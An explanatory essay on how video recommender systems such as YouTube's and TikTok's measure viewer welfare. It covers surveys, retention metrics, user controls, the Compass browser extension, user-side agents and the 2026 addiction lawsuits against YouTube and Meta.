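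To address this, YouTube uses trained evaluators around the world to assess whether a video delivers on its promise, what expertise its subject requires, what reputation its speaker and channel have, and whether it is misleading or could cause harm. Medical experts help with health claims. YouTube trains models on these assessments to evaluate every video on the site. It recommends authoritative videos on news and information topics more, and borderline videos less.

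In the United States, the 2019 version of this policy led people to spend 70% less time on borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. This is strong evidence that YouTube can enforce a standard of accuracy, but not that the standard is always right. YouTube itself says there is often no clear consensus about misinformation.

YouTube writes that clicks, minutes watched, surveys and likes can all be "overruled" by its responsibility to viewers and society. So even by its own description, YouTube aims to satisfy viewers only within limits that they didn't set.

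### Recommendations change the tastes that judge them

Lerman distinguishes what people do from what they prefer and what they value, and warns that the feed may reshape their values over time. If it does, the recommendations will have influenced what viewers say when asked about them.

In April, a viewer might give woodworking videos four stars and celebrity gossip three. After a month of watching gossip, they might give gossip five and woodworking three. After a month of watching woodworking videos instead, they might give woodworking five and gossip two. Either feed would look like the right choice by the viewer's ratings at the end of the month, but only the woodworking feed would by their April ratings.

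People are often glad that their tastes changed, so judging everything by a viewer's original tastes is unsatisfactory. In YouTube's account of its recommender, Cristos Goodrow writes that animated explanations helped his eldest son understand linear algebra. Few people who come to love a difficult subject would have rated it highly at first.

Lerman describes an experiment called MusicLab, in which people could download songs by unknown artists from a list ranked by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. The same songs became hits in some groups and failures in others, and their quality poorly predicted their success. This shows that a ranking can shape what people choose, but it is harder to establish whether it changes what they like.

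A platform could test whether feeds change viewers' tastes by giving two random groups different feeds for several months, then asking both to rate the same videos. Any difference in the ratings would be caused by the feeds. The platform could also ask viewers whether they welcomed the change, but those who came to love gossip might be as pleased with their new taste as those who took up woodworking.

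### Whose gains count for more?

Even if a platform could measure each viewer's welfare perfectly, it would have to combine millions of results into a decision. Suppose a new ranking makes 95 out of 100 viewers better off by one point and the other five worse off by ten points each. The total rises by 95 − 50 = 45 points, so a team that looked at the average would launch it. A team that counted each loss twice would get 95 − 100 = −5 points and would not launch it.

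Cunningham and colleagues note that what looks like a 1% change for everyone may be a 10% change for a tenth of users. Their example is diet videos, which are harmless to many people but could be very bad for someone with an eating disorder. Google's correction for survey bias reduced unsatisfying viewing in almost every group but slightly increased it among the people who respond to surveys most. Christakopoulou and colleagues judged the gains elsewhere to be worth this increase, which seems reasonable, but it is a moral judgement as well as a statistical one.

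Valued watchtime implicitly weights viewers by the number of hours they value. A person who watches for four hours a day and values half of that time contributes two hours to the total, while someone who watches for 30 minutes and values all of it contributes half an hour. The first viewer counts for four times as much, although the second has been better served. Counting people instead of hours would remove this difference in weight.

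Viewers may also use star ratings differently, so that one person's three means the same as another's five. Comparing each rating with the viewer's average rating corrects for this, but then a viewer who is unhappy with everything looks the same as one who is happy with everything.

One alternative is to focus on the worst-affected viewers. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5% of viewers most exposed to it, rather than the average amount seen. This approach suits harms that a few people suffer badly, but it helps less in deciding how much enjoyment the other 95% should give up.

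Recommendations also affect people who never open the app. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* gives the example of informative content, which may please a viewer less than entertainment in the short term but helps society by informing its citizens.

### Three accounts of one evening

These problems reflect a disagreement about what welfare is. Philosophers usually divide the answers into three groups, a division Derek Parfit helped make standard in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. According to preference theories, it goes well when people get what they want. According to objective list theories, certain goods, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, benefit people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

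The three accounts can rank the same evenings differently. Suppose someone opens YouTube at nine o'clock to find a recipe for tomorrow's dinner and plans to go to bed early. The table gives invented scores out of ten for three ways the evening could go.

| How the evening goes | Pleasure | Satisfied preferences | Goods such as knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy clips until midnight | 9 | 2 | 1 |
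| The recipe in ten minutes, then bed | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| A harrowing documentary about a famine | 2 | 5 | 9 |

The comedy is best by the standard of pleasure, the recipe by the standard of preferences, and the documentary by the standard of knowledge. All three of each video's scores could be accurate, and we still couldn't learn from a survey which standard to maximise.

Each account of welfare has a well-known weakness. Hedonism holds that a person's welfare depends only on how their life feels. Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they liked. Many people wouldn't plug in for life, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel. Hedonism also has trouble explaining how a false belief could be bad for someone it never makes unhappy, such as a contented flat-earther.

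Preference theories explain what is wrong there, if he would rather know the truth. But preferences can rest on ignorance or habit, so some philosophers count only what a person would want if fully informed. That is much harder to measure, because a platform has no record of what its viewers would want if they knew everything relevant. Viewers' tastes also change, as described above, and a platform deserves less credit for satisfying preferences it helped create.

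Objective lists avoid that circle, because knowledge stays on the list even when a viewer's tastes change. They can also explain why a sad documentary may be worth watching. But someone has to write the list, and people reasonably disagree about what belongs on it. A hedonist, for example, would object to Deng and colleagues' scale of video depth, which works like a list with one item and places dance and comedy at the bottom.

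Existing measures reflect different accounts of welfare, though their designers often don't say so. Kuaishou's question about the current experience is closest to hedonism. Watch time is a crude measure for a preference theory, and asking people whether they got what they came for would be a better one. YouTube's rules about accuracy resemble an objective list. A platform could first look for evenings that do well on all three accounts, since those are the easy cases. The recipe would be a fairly safe choice because it never comes last in the table.

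### Do people return because they benefit or out of habit?

Many companies avoid choosing an account of welfare by measuring whether people come back. According to PPC Land, Beaupré said in the September 2026 interview that YouTube aims for long-term value to the viewer, measured by whether people return and feel that the platform delivered. Tracking returns has the advantage of covering every viewer without a survey, and the data may well reflect an evening that ends in disgust.

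There is evidence that good content keeps people coming back. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its protections against clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month they were more active than other users by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active. Yu and colleagues report that at TikTok the share of "I like it" survey answers correlates strongly with the number of daily users. Zielnicki and colleagues write that higher retention at Netflix "should reflect greater consumer welfare", but decline to say how much better off its viewers are.

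Return visits are a poor measure of how much viewers benefit when people return for other reasons. Someone may open the app 40 times a day out of habit, while another person may have learned to fix a tap and have no reason to come back. Judged by return visits, the first person would seem to have benefited far more. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of recommenders, arguing that retention-based goals often fail to address addiction and weakened relationships, and can make them worse.

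YouTube advises creators to make their channel "a routine" that viewers "anticipate". A routine can be a pleasure, like a favourite programme on Sunday evenings. But viewers then return partly out of habit, so each visit is weaker evidence that they have considered the alternatives.

Meta has used a survey to try to measure viewers' intention to return. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked people after a video how likely they were to come back for more posts like it. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and compared them with answers to two other questions from separate samples. Answers to the new question better predicted who would return the next day. Unlike Kuaishou's survey, the question could appear even after a viewer had skipped the video.

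When averaged by person and type of content, answers about whether people expected to return had a correlation of 0.63 with whether videos were worth their time. About 60% of the variation in one is therefore unexplained by the other (1 − 0.63² = 0.60). The correlation averaged 0.69 for subjects such as learning and DIY but only 0.51 for celebrities, technology and fashion. People seem to expect to return for some kinds of video without rating them as equally worthwhile.

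The ranking that Meta built on these answers improved retention, engagement and content quality in a 14-day test. The researchers treat the intention to return as a form of long-term value. But they set out to predict whether viewers would visit the next day, and a person with a strong habit would be right to say they were very likely to do so.

Asking a random sample of returning viewers whether they had meant to open the app would help separate the two. In the study of 86,402 app sessions that Ahmed and colleagues cite, whether people had meant to open the app was a better guide than session length to how meaningful they found the session.

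### No single metric, and one signal fewer

YouTube says that "No metric on its own is a good indicator of value." Beaupré explained that click-through rate falls as a video reaches people beyond its core fans, time spent watching can be wasted, and likes and comments each reflect only part of a video's value. He also said that the weight given to each metric varies between people, moments and devices.

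Weighting signals differently by device is sensible, because the same signal can mean different things on each. Someone who has put the remote down won't press a like button even if they love the film. But the system still needs a common target. To learn that a like is worth more on a phone, it needs an outcome for likes to predict, such as a survey answer or a return visit. That outcome is the real objective, and the other metrics are evidence about it. Beaupré's description suggests that YouTube uses return visits and some measure of how viewers feel as its objective, but he gave no figures or formula that would let outsiders check.

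In June 2026, YouTube replaced the thumbs-up on Shorts with a heart and retired the dislike button without a direct substitute, according to its announcement. Trade reports had described the heart as replacing the dislike button. YouTube explained that a dislike could mean anything from bad sound to "not my cup of tea". Viewers can still choose "Not Interested" or "Don't recommend this channel", which Social Media Today says are in a menu. It also reports that creators would stop receiving new dislike counts for Shorts at the end of June.

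YouTube is right that the old button was ambiguous. A viewer who pressed it because they disliked the sound may have wanted more videos on the same subject. But fewer people will express displeasure if it takes more taps. YouTube hasn't published the real figures, but suppose 1,000 people would have pressed dislike and 60% of them wanted less of the same. The button would have supplied 600 correct warnings. A menu option that was right 95% of the time but that only 100 people used would supply 95.

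### Treating value as a hidden quantity

Researchers have proposed a more systematic way to combine imperfect signals. Psychologists can't observe intelligence or personality directly, so they infer them from many observable answers and then argue about whether the inference is valid. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, apply the same approach to recommendations. A person either values an item or doesn't, and the ranking score is:

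score = probability that the viewer values the item, given everything they did with it

The designer defines "value" by picking an anchor, a strong form of explicit feedback whose meaning seems clear. On Twitter, the researchers chose the "See less often" button and assumed that people who press it almost never value the post. The designer then interprets other behaviours by their statistical relationship to the anchor.

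The method also needs to know how often people do things like clicking when they value an item and when they don't. The researchers estimate this by comparing randomly chosen recommendations with those an algorithm picked, on the assumption that the algorithm's picks contain more valuable items. For example, suppose that people click on 10% of random items and 16% of the algorithm's, and that they value 30% of the random items and 60% of the algorithm's. Then:

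0.3a + 0.7b = 0.10

0.6a + 0.4b = 0.16

Here a is the chance of a click on a valued item and b is the chance of a click on any other item. The solution is a = 0.24 and b = 0.04, so people are six times as likely to click on an item they value. But the shares of valued items are assumptions. If people valued 50% of the algorithm's picks instead of 60%, a would be 0.31 and b would be 0.01, and people would seem 31 times as likely to click on an item they value. The researchers warn that their estimate is rough, and that an algorithm built to attract clicks will get more of them for reasons other than value.

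The researchers tested the method on millions of Twitter users. The model ranked a retweet as stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply as stronger evidence than a click, though they hadn't specified that order. They chose not to judge the method by whether engagement rose, because they argued that engagement isn't value. That is more consistent than the evaluation of *MTRec*, which took longer viewing as a sign of greater satisfaction, but it leaves them without a simple number to show that the method works. A different anchor would also have given "value" a different meaning.

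Other proposals start from what a person gives up by following a recommendation. Research on recommenders usually defines "regret" as the system's loss from making a poor suggestion, but Uğurel and Yabe define it as the user's loss. If a film was worth 6 to someone who would have got 8 from an early night, the regret is 2, even if nothing else in the catalogue was worth more than 6. Very few studies of recommenders take this approach, and applying it to video would require information about viewers' lives away from the screen.

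Cunningham and colleagues favour more modest steps. They think the most promising options in the near term are wider use of surveys about individual items and better measures of quality. Five of the seven platforms at their workshop already used such surveys.

### Who gave the platform the right to decide?

A platform that acts on any account of welfare can be accused of paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. The objection is that adults may watch what they like, and that an advertising company is a poor judge of how they should live. It knows little about their circumstances, it profits more from some ideas of a good life than others, and a mistaken idea would affect billions of people at once.

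The usual reply is that a recommender can't be neutral, because it has to put some video first, and maximising minutes is also a decision about what people should see. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* argues that it may be impossible to avoid the bad without defining the good. For example, a rule against recommending false stories doesn't settle which true stories a news service should put at the top.

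This shows that a platform must choose an objective, but not that every objective is equally intrusive. A platform that ranks a video lower because the viewer tends to regret similar ones is relying on the viewer's own judgement. The objection has much more force when the platform ranks a video lower because it considers the video shallow.

Some cases are hard even with that distinction. If software can infer that someone has an eating disorder, and research shows that diet videos make such people worse, should the platform withhold the videos they ask for? *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* raises the question without answering it. The platform would have to either refuse a clear request or risk making an ill person worse. Privacy is also a reason not to make the inference, but without the inference the platform can't protect the people most at risk.

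Even when a company uses surveys to let viewers decide, it still writes the questions. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Demoting misinformation may well have been right, but a company that picks its question this way is using viewers' answers to defend a judgement it has already made.

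## Do reminders, controls and new objectives serve viewers better?

A platform can try to protect viewers without defining welfare, for example by telling them when it's time to stop. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly videos reminding viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. Luo and colleagues found that the campaign instead increased use of the app, by 14.75% between 1 and 5 a.m. and by 2.18% overall, relative to a comparison group.

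### How one reminder changed the feed

The platform randomly placed 10% of its registered viewers in the campaign group, and Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 people from each group. The campaign changed the ranking formula in only one way:

score of a sleep reminder = usual score + b

The bonus b applied only to the campaign group, between 1 and 5 a.m., and until a reminder first appeared in the viewer's feed. Each person therefore got at most one boosted reminder, on an app that offers the average viewer about 400 videos a day.

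About 18.5% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the comparison group, who could still come across the videos without the bonus. Only about one person in six therefore received a reminder because of the campaign. If the whole effect came from those people, their late-night use rose by about 93%.

For eight weeks after the campaign ended, late-night use in the campaign group stayed between 3.6% and 6.9% higher. Total use stayed nearly 1% higher for six weeks, and then the difference faded.

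Luo and colleagues explain this with the feedback loop described earlier, in which a recommender rarely shows a viewer some kind of video and so never collects evidence that the viewer would like it. The reminders starred celebrities, and the recommender may have been showing some viewers too little celebrity entertainment. When those viewers watched a reminder, they provided that missing evidence, and the recommender changed what it offered them. The researchers call this forced exploration.

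The viewers' feeds partly support this explanation. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games took up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations than in the comparison group, and anime a 2.5% larger share, while the share for books fell by 2.4%. The largest gains were in categories that celebrity fans already tended to see. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change didn't cover, stayed the same.

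The reminders' effect didn't fade quickly, as it should have if they had merely been a novelty or had drawn attention to the pleasures of staying up. Viewers also became more likely to watch what the app offered them in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrities. If the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrity content, the increase should have been especially large for celebrity-related videos. Luo and colleagues can't rule out that the celebrities made people fonder of the app in general, though live-stream viewing didn't change, which is evidence against this.

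Some of the results fit the explanation less well. The share of celebrity entertainment rose by 0.6% in the weeks after the campaign, much less than the share of games. The researchers expected the largest change among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between groups could be due to chance. Because people were assigned at random, the experiment is strong evidence that the campaign increased viewing. The researchers had to infer why from the feeds, because they couldn't observe what the recommender had learned about each person.

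They didn't measure welfare either. A better-matched feed could benefit someone watching in the afternoon, but watching at 3 a.m. usually replaces sleep. In the two-selves model, the extra viewing could mean that the videos stayed interesting for longer or that they became harder to stop watching. The campaign failed at its own aim of reducing late-night use, though a team judged on watch time would have called it a success.

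Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could deliberately use similar campaigns to discover hidden tastes, though they acknowledge that this conflicts with a sleep reminder's purpose. If their explanation is right, a platform that wants people to sleep could keep responses to the reminders out of its training data. It could also show a plain notice outside the feed, so there would be no video to learn from. The experiment tested neither option.

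### When demoting videos suited both sides

YouTube had a better result when it changed its ranking to improve what people saw. In 2015 it began to demote sensational, tabloid-style videos on viewers' homepages. Watch time fell at first but then recovered, for a reported gain of 0.5%.

Watch time rose in both cases, but only the sleep campaign was supposed to reduce it. YouTube wanted better recommendations, and more watch time is compatible with that goal. The delay also makes sense if a lurid homepage attracts clicks at first but gradually makes people less inclined to visit. YouTube hasn't shown that this happened, and it gives no margin of error for the 0.5% or any measure of viewers' satisfaction with the change.

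When a platform demotes a video, it recommends the video less but doesn't remove it. YouTube demotes borderline videos and aims to keep views that come from recommendations of them below 0.5% of all views. People who want such a video can still search for it or subscribe to the channel, so demotion interferes less with their choices than a ban would.

A platform could use other judgements in the same way, such as predicted valued watchtime or the content depth scores described earlier. The tabloid result is encouraging for changes that remove something many viewers dislike, but it is weaker evidence for promoting demanding videos, which viewers may respect but not choose to watch.

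### Do "Not interested" buttons work?

Viewers can also correct a feed themselves. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) tested YouTube's buttons with simulated viewers, in what is called a sock puppet audit. Each simulated viewer watched 40 videos on one of four topics, such as right-wing politics or criticism of religion. It then repeatedly used one method to try to get rid of the topic, such as disliking videos, deleting them from the watch history, or pressing "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel".

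Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage on average. No method significantly reduced the unwanted recommendations beside a playing video, though watching videos on the topic had not increased those much.

The researchers also surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States and found that 44% didn't know the button existed. Of those who knew about it, 82.8% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, or about 46% of everyone surveyed. They rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5. They thought "Don't recommend channel" worked better, but the audit found the opposite.

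An earlier study for Mozilla by Ricks and McCrosky, which Liu and colleagues summarise, had real people use a "Stop recommending" button in their browsers that triggered one of YouTube's own buttons. "Don't recommend channel" worked best, but participants generally found YouTube's controls ineffective. The two studies' results may differ because real people can press a button and then watch a similar video, whereas the simulated viewers never contradicted themselves.

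Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, examined that kind of inconsistency on TikTok. They copied one account's viewing history to several new accounts, which let them compare the effects of different behaviour by "viewers" with identical histories. Cooking videos soon made up 44.5% of the feed for an account that had shown an interest in cooking, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything.

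The researchers then had the copies behave differently for the next 200 videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it, and 4.75% for those that pressed "Not interested". The last figure was close to that of an account with no known interests. In 15 longer runs covering cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button did better than skipping in ten and about as well in the other five.

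In the final stage, some accounts went back to watching every video on the topic, while others kept rejecting them. The table shows how often the first group got significantly more of these videos than the second.

| Topic | Returned after skipping | Returned after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

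Kaplan and colleagues describe these returns as relapses, but whether they are a fault depends on the viewer. Someone who has become interested in cooking again would want to see more cooking videos. Someone trying to give up gambling may watch a few betting videos in a weak moment and then get more of them. TikTok can't distinguish between these two viewers by what they watch, so it would need to let viewers say that a refusal should last. Its keyword filters might do this, but the audit didn't test them.

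The button is also hard to find. Viewers have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video, and neither is an obvious way to reject something.

Results like these can quickly go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and found significant changes. Watching had the strongest effect on the feed, especially when a simulated viewer watched for longer or more than once. Data from TikTok also suggested that the recommender may have ignored some of the simulated viewers' deliberate actions, such as likes. The YouTube audit used data from August 2022, so its 88% figure may no longer hold.

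### Asking for a feed in words

Newer controls let viewers ask for what they want instead of rejecting videos one at a time. In 2025, YouTube began testing a feed built from a viewer's written request, and it announced a full version in September 2026, according to *YouTube is finally giving you more control over what shows up* (Keverenge, 2026). The request can describe a topic, a type of video or a mood (Sharma, 2026, *YouTube's latest trick lets you build a custom feed*).

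The rollout began in the United States on 22 October. *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members* (Rijo, 2026) gives the example of a request for "guided meditations under 10 minutes". This request specifies a subject and a maximum length, which a recommender would otherwise have to guess from clicks and minutes watched. Each request becomes a separate feed at the top of the Home page and expires if the viewer doesn't use it for 30 days.

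People without a Premium subscription can keep three of these feeds, and subscribers, who pay $15.99 a month, can keep eight. Viewers must also let YouTube record what they watch and search for. Those who have turned off their watch history, for instance to limit tracking, lose the feeds and the rest of the new top bar, so they have less control over their recommendations.

YouTube still chooses and orders the videos in a custom feed, so a request for woodworking can keep out gossip but still bring up padded woodworking videos. In late October, YouTube was still tracking the effect on creators' views and revenue. To find out whether viewers benefit, it would also need to compare satisfaction and regret between people who have the feature and a random group who don't.

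Liu and colleagues note that Instagram and TikTok have also experimented with controls for removing unwanted content. All such tools are limited in practice because viewers have to remember to use them.

### Compass prompts viewers while they watch

Compass, a browser extension that Barua and colleagues tested on YouTube Shorts, is meant to solve that problem by bringing the controls to the viewer. If someone watches several clips of video games and then dislikes one, the extension asks whether they want to avoid video games. It also asks whether borderline videos match their earlier requests, and occasionally summarizes what they have been watching.

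The extension then changes the feed in three steps:

1. It reads the queue of videos that YouTube has loaded in advance. A language model describes each one from its title, tags and thumbnails, and the software compares the description with the viewer's requests.
2. If fewer than 6% of the videos in the past 48 hours match something the viewer asked to see more of, the extension searches for suitable videos and "watches" and likes them in a background tab. YouTube's recommender takes this as a sign of interest.
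3. If the recommender doesn't respond, the extension inserts a matching video itself. It also hides videos that match something the viewer wants to avoid.

In the ten-day study of 15 people, those with the full version of the extension refined their requests 11.5 times on average. The others had a basic version with a separate settings page, much like the controls that platforms offer. They made one refinement in total, and one participant forgot the extension existed, calling it "out of sight, out of mind".

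People with the full version saw more of the videos they had asked for and spent 58.7% of their watch time on them, compared with 21.0% in the other group. They also felt more in control of the feed, and the variety of videos was about the same in both groups. But the full version didn't significantly reduce unwanted content, and although its users rated their time as better spent, the difference could have been due to chance.

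The full version's advantage may partly have been a head start. Its feeds matched people's requests well from the beginning and then stayed level, while the other group's feeds improved by about six percentage points more per session. The other group was still behind at the end, but a longer study might have found a smaller gap.

The study can't show whether Compass makes people watch more or less, because the researchers fixed each session at 30 minutes. They recruited participants through personal contacts and word of mouth, paid them $80 each, and had them use a computer, although most people watch short videos on phones. Someone who wants to stop scrolling at 11 would need different evidence, such as how often Compass users stop when they meant to.

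Compass also works partly by giving YouTube false information. If millions of people used it, the site's records would include many views that never happened. That could skew recommendations for viewers who never installed the extension.

### When viewers misreport their tastes together

Some people try to influence other viewers' feeds. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of platforms with recommendations, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to change what others saw. People have also organised campaigns to like and comment on work by creators they believe the algorithm suppresses.

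Such a campaign can work because recommenders learn about each person partly from others. In the researchers' model, ratings form a table with one row per viewer and one column per item. The recommender has part of the table and estimates the rest by keeping only the strongest patterns, a method called low-rank approximation. A small group with unusual tastes forms a weak pattern, so the recommender may discard it and offer those people whatever the majority likes.

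In a simplified example with invented numbers, the recommender detects a taste only if its ratings total at least 1,000 points. A hundred folk fans each give folk music 8 points, and the total of 800 is too low. Then 100 pop fans, who each give pop 9 points, agree to rate folk 3 points higher than they really would. The total rises to 1,100, and the folk fans start to get folk music. The pop fans still get pop because they rate it higher. If they had each given folk 10 points, the recommender might have misclassified them as folk fans.

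Fedorova and colleagues prove that a campaign within the right range can improve some people's recommendations without making anyone else's worse. The campaign requires members of the majority to care at least slightly about the minority, because they make the effort while the minority gets the better feed. It also overcomes the limit, described earlier, on what one viewer can achieve alone.

The researchers also simulated a campaign with records from the book site Goodreads. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, then altered its training data to look as if most fans of popular books had added niche ones to their shelves. Recommendations for readers with niche tastes improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But the simulated campaign included 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books, and few real campaigns could recruit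 that many.

The platform may gain as well. If it wants accurate recommendations, it gets them, and if it wants engagement, the protesters supply extra likes and views. A campaign against an algorithm can therefore increase the platform's advertising space. The same technique works for people with worse motives, such as those who organise fake negative reviews.

### An agent between viewer and platform

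A viewer could instead use an AI agent that removes or reorders the platform's suggestions before showing them. Unlike a platform's recommender, the agent could follow an instruction to show nothing after 11 p.m., even if the next video would be hard to resist. Compass is an early, limited version of such an agent.

Gamba and colleagues compare such agents with older tools that were supposed to act for their users. Ad blockers are the closest precedent. Volunteers maintained public lists of what to block, and anyone who disagreed could copy a list and change it. By the late 2010s, one blocker, Adblock Plus, had an estimated 100 million users.

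In 2019 Google, which sells advertising and makes the Chrome browser, announced a new system for browser extensions. It still allows ad blockers, but they have to give Chrome a limited number of filtering rules in advance instead of inspecting and cancelling each request as it happens. Google said the change would make Chrome safer and faster. Developers disagree about how much it weakened ad blockers. The older system still works on Firefox, so people who want it have to switch browsers.

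A feed agent would be vulnerable in the same way. Gamba and colleagues explain that any agent needs somewhere to run, data to reason from and an objective. Compass depends on YouTube sending the list of upcoming videos in a format the extension can read. If YouTube changed that format, the extension could stop working. A platform would have a reason to make such a change if agents reduced viewing or removed ads.

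The company that supplies the agent may also have its own interests. Automated financial advisers, another of Gamba and colleagues' examples, often earn money from products they or their partners sell. Defaults also influence people's choices. When one service set a default of 50% in shares, people who had previously held only shares tended to keep it. If viewers accept an agent's default settings as readily, whoever chooses those settings will decide much of what they watch.

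An agent can work well while leaving people with less say. Spam filters greatly improved most inboxes, but large email providers' private systems replaced block lists whose rules outsiders could see and challenge. Gamba and colleagues see signs of a similar pattern in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to other software. Anthropic released it in 2024 and later gave it to a foundation whose governing board consists of platform providers, with no formal place for groups representing users. The researchers think these arrangements are still new enough to change.

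Even an agent that served only the viewer would sometimes have to choose between what the viewer asked for on Monday morning and something different they asked for on Monday night. A platform faces the same choice, but unlike the agent, it earns more if the viewer watches for longer that evening.

### Who pays, and who can switch it off?

These remedies put the cost and the control in different hands.

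| Remedy | Who bears the cost | Who controls it | Whose goal it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity sleep reminders | The platform, and viewers who lost sleep | The platform | Meant for viewers' rest, but increased the platform's watch time |
| Demoting tabloid videos | The creators of those videos | YouTube | Viewers who dislike them, and YouTube once watch time recovered |
| "Not interested" buttons | Viewers, in effort | The platform, which decides what a press does | Viewers, if they know about the button |
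| Custom feeds | Viewers, in effort and data, plus a fee for more than three | YouTube | Viewers' stated wishes and YouTube's subscription sales |
| Compass | Whoever pays for the language models | Viewers, while YouTube's site allows it | Viewers' considered wishes |
| Collective campaigns | Participants, in time spent on things they wouldn't choose | Organisers and participants | People with minority tastes, and often the platform |
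| A viewer's own agent | The viewer or the agent's supplier | Whoever sets its defaults and its access to the platform | The viewer, unless the supplier earns money from the choice |

Platforms more readily adopt the measures that least reduce their watch time and income. When YouTube demoted tabloid videos, other people lost the views and YouTube's own watch time recovered. Buttons and custom feeds do it little harm if people keep watching for as long as before. An agent that ended the evening's viewing at a time the viewer had chosen would directly reduce the platform's advertising income. The platform would also have to cooperate with the agent, or at least tolerate it, for the agent to see the feed at all.

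## What have courts and regulators done about designs that prolong viewing?

Over about five years, schools, individuals and state attorneys general in the United States have filed more than 10,000 lawsuits accusing YouTube, Meta, TikTok and Snap of making products that addict children. The plaintiffs blame features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, according to Claims Journal's *YouTube Finalizing Multibillion-Dollar Settlement With Schools Over Social Media Addiction Claims* (2026). In the first trial of an individual's claim, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable on 25 March 2026 for harming a young woman.

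### The Los Angeles verdict

The woman, identified in court papers as K.G.M., was 20 and testified that she began using social media sites when she was as young as six. She said she became addicted as a child and that this worsened her mental health struggles. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants.

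Section 230, part of a 1996 law, protects websites from liability for what other people post, so her lawyers focused on design. They argued that features such as autoplay could make people's use longer and less intentional. In terms of the two-selves model, they were claiming that the design strengthened the impulsive self.

YouTube's lawyers replied that YouTube is a service for sharing and streaming video, not a social media platform. Cristos Goodrow, who had led the effort to reach a billion hours of viewing a day, testified that YouTube wanted people to find what they wanted quickly. A lawyer told the jurors how Goodrow's pay had risen with the share price. Neither argument proves much, because autoplay can prolong viewing whatever the service calls itself, and an executive who profits from longer viewing may still believe that it is good for viewers.

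The jury found that negligence by both Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., and awarded her $3 million. It also found that the companies had acted with malice, which in California law can mean consciously disregarding other people's safety. After hearing more evidence, the jurors added $3 million in punitive damages, according to *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026). Meta's share of the total was $4.2 million (70%) and YouTube's was $1.8 million (30%). The award doesn't show how much of the harm came from autoplay, notifications or recommendations.

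YouTube takes in $1.8 million about every 21 minutes, based on its latest quarterly ad revenue, so the verdict matters more for the other cases. About 5,900 similar suits were pending in California's state and federal courts in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google's YouTube Settles Case Over Social Media Harm to Children* (2026). If each cost YouTube $1.8 million, the total would be $10.6 billion, which is nearly three months of ad revenue. The real figure could be very different, since some suits may fail and others may settle for less or more.

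Both companies asked the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. YouTube argued that K.G.M. had "directly targeted speech" by attacking likes, notifications and curated feeds. It also argued that the punitive damages had no basis because nothing showed it had actually believed its service was harming young people. Kuhl rejected the requests on 9 June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

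Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube followed on 13 July. Such appeals often take more than a year. Unlike a jury's verdict, a published appeal ruling on Section 230 or free speech would bind California's trial courts, so the appeals could affect far more people than the original award.

### YouTube and Meta settle

YouTube has so far avoided a second verdict. In June 2026 it reached a confidential settlement with R.K.C., a 16-year-old from Florida who said he had started using social media at about eight, become addicted, lost sleep and had depression and anxiety. His lawyers said that YouTube's decision to settle "speaks for itself", but a company may also settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial it expects to win.

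YouTube has also settled with schools. In May, the four companies paid $27 million to Breathitt County School District in Kentucky, which has fewer than 2,000 students. YouTube paid slightly more than $2 million of that. By November, YouTube had agreed in principle to pay school districts across the country around $3 billion, or about 25 days of its ad revenue, and to add safeguards for teenagers. A majority of the districts still have to accept, and thousands of individual suits against YouTube remain active.

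Boninger (2026), in *Taken for a Googley Ride*, warns that the Breathitt agreement could become a template. She objects that it entrenches Google's products in the district's schools and releases Google from responsibility for future harms. A district that accepted such terms would get money for past problems but lose much of its power to object if the product became harder to stop using.

Meta went to trial in August in federal court in Oakland against California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, testified in the opening days that the company put user numbers before child safety. The jury never reached a verdict, because Meta settled with nearly every state on 26 August. It agreed to pay up to about $17 billion and admitted no wrongdoing.

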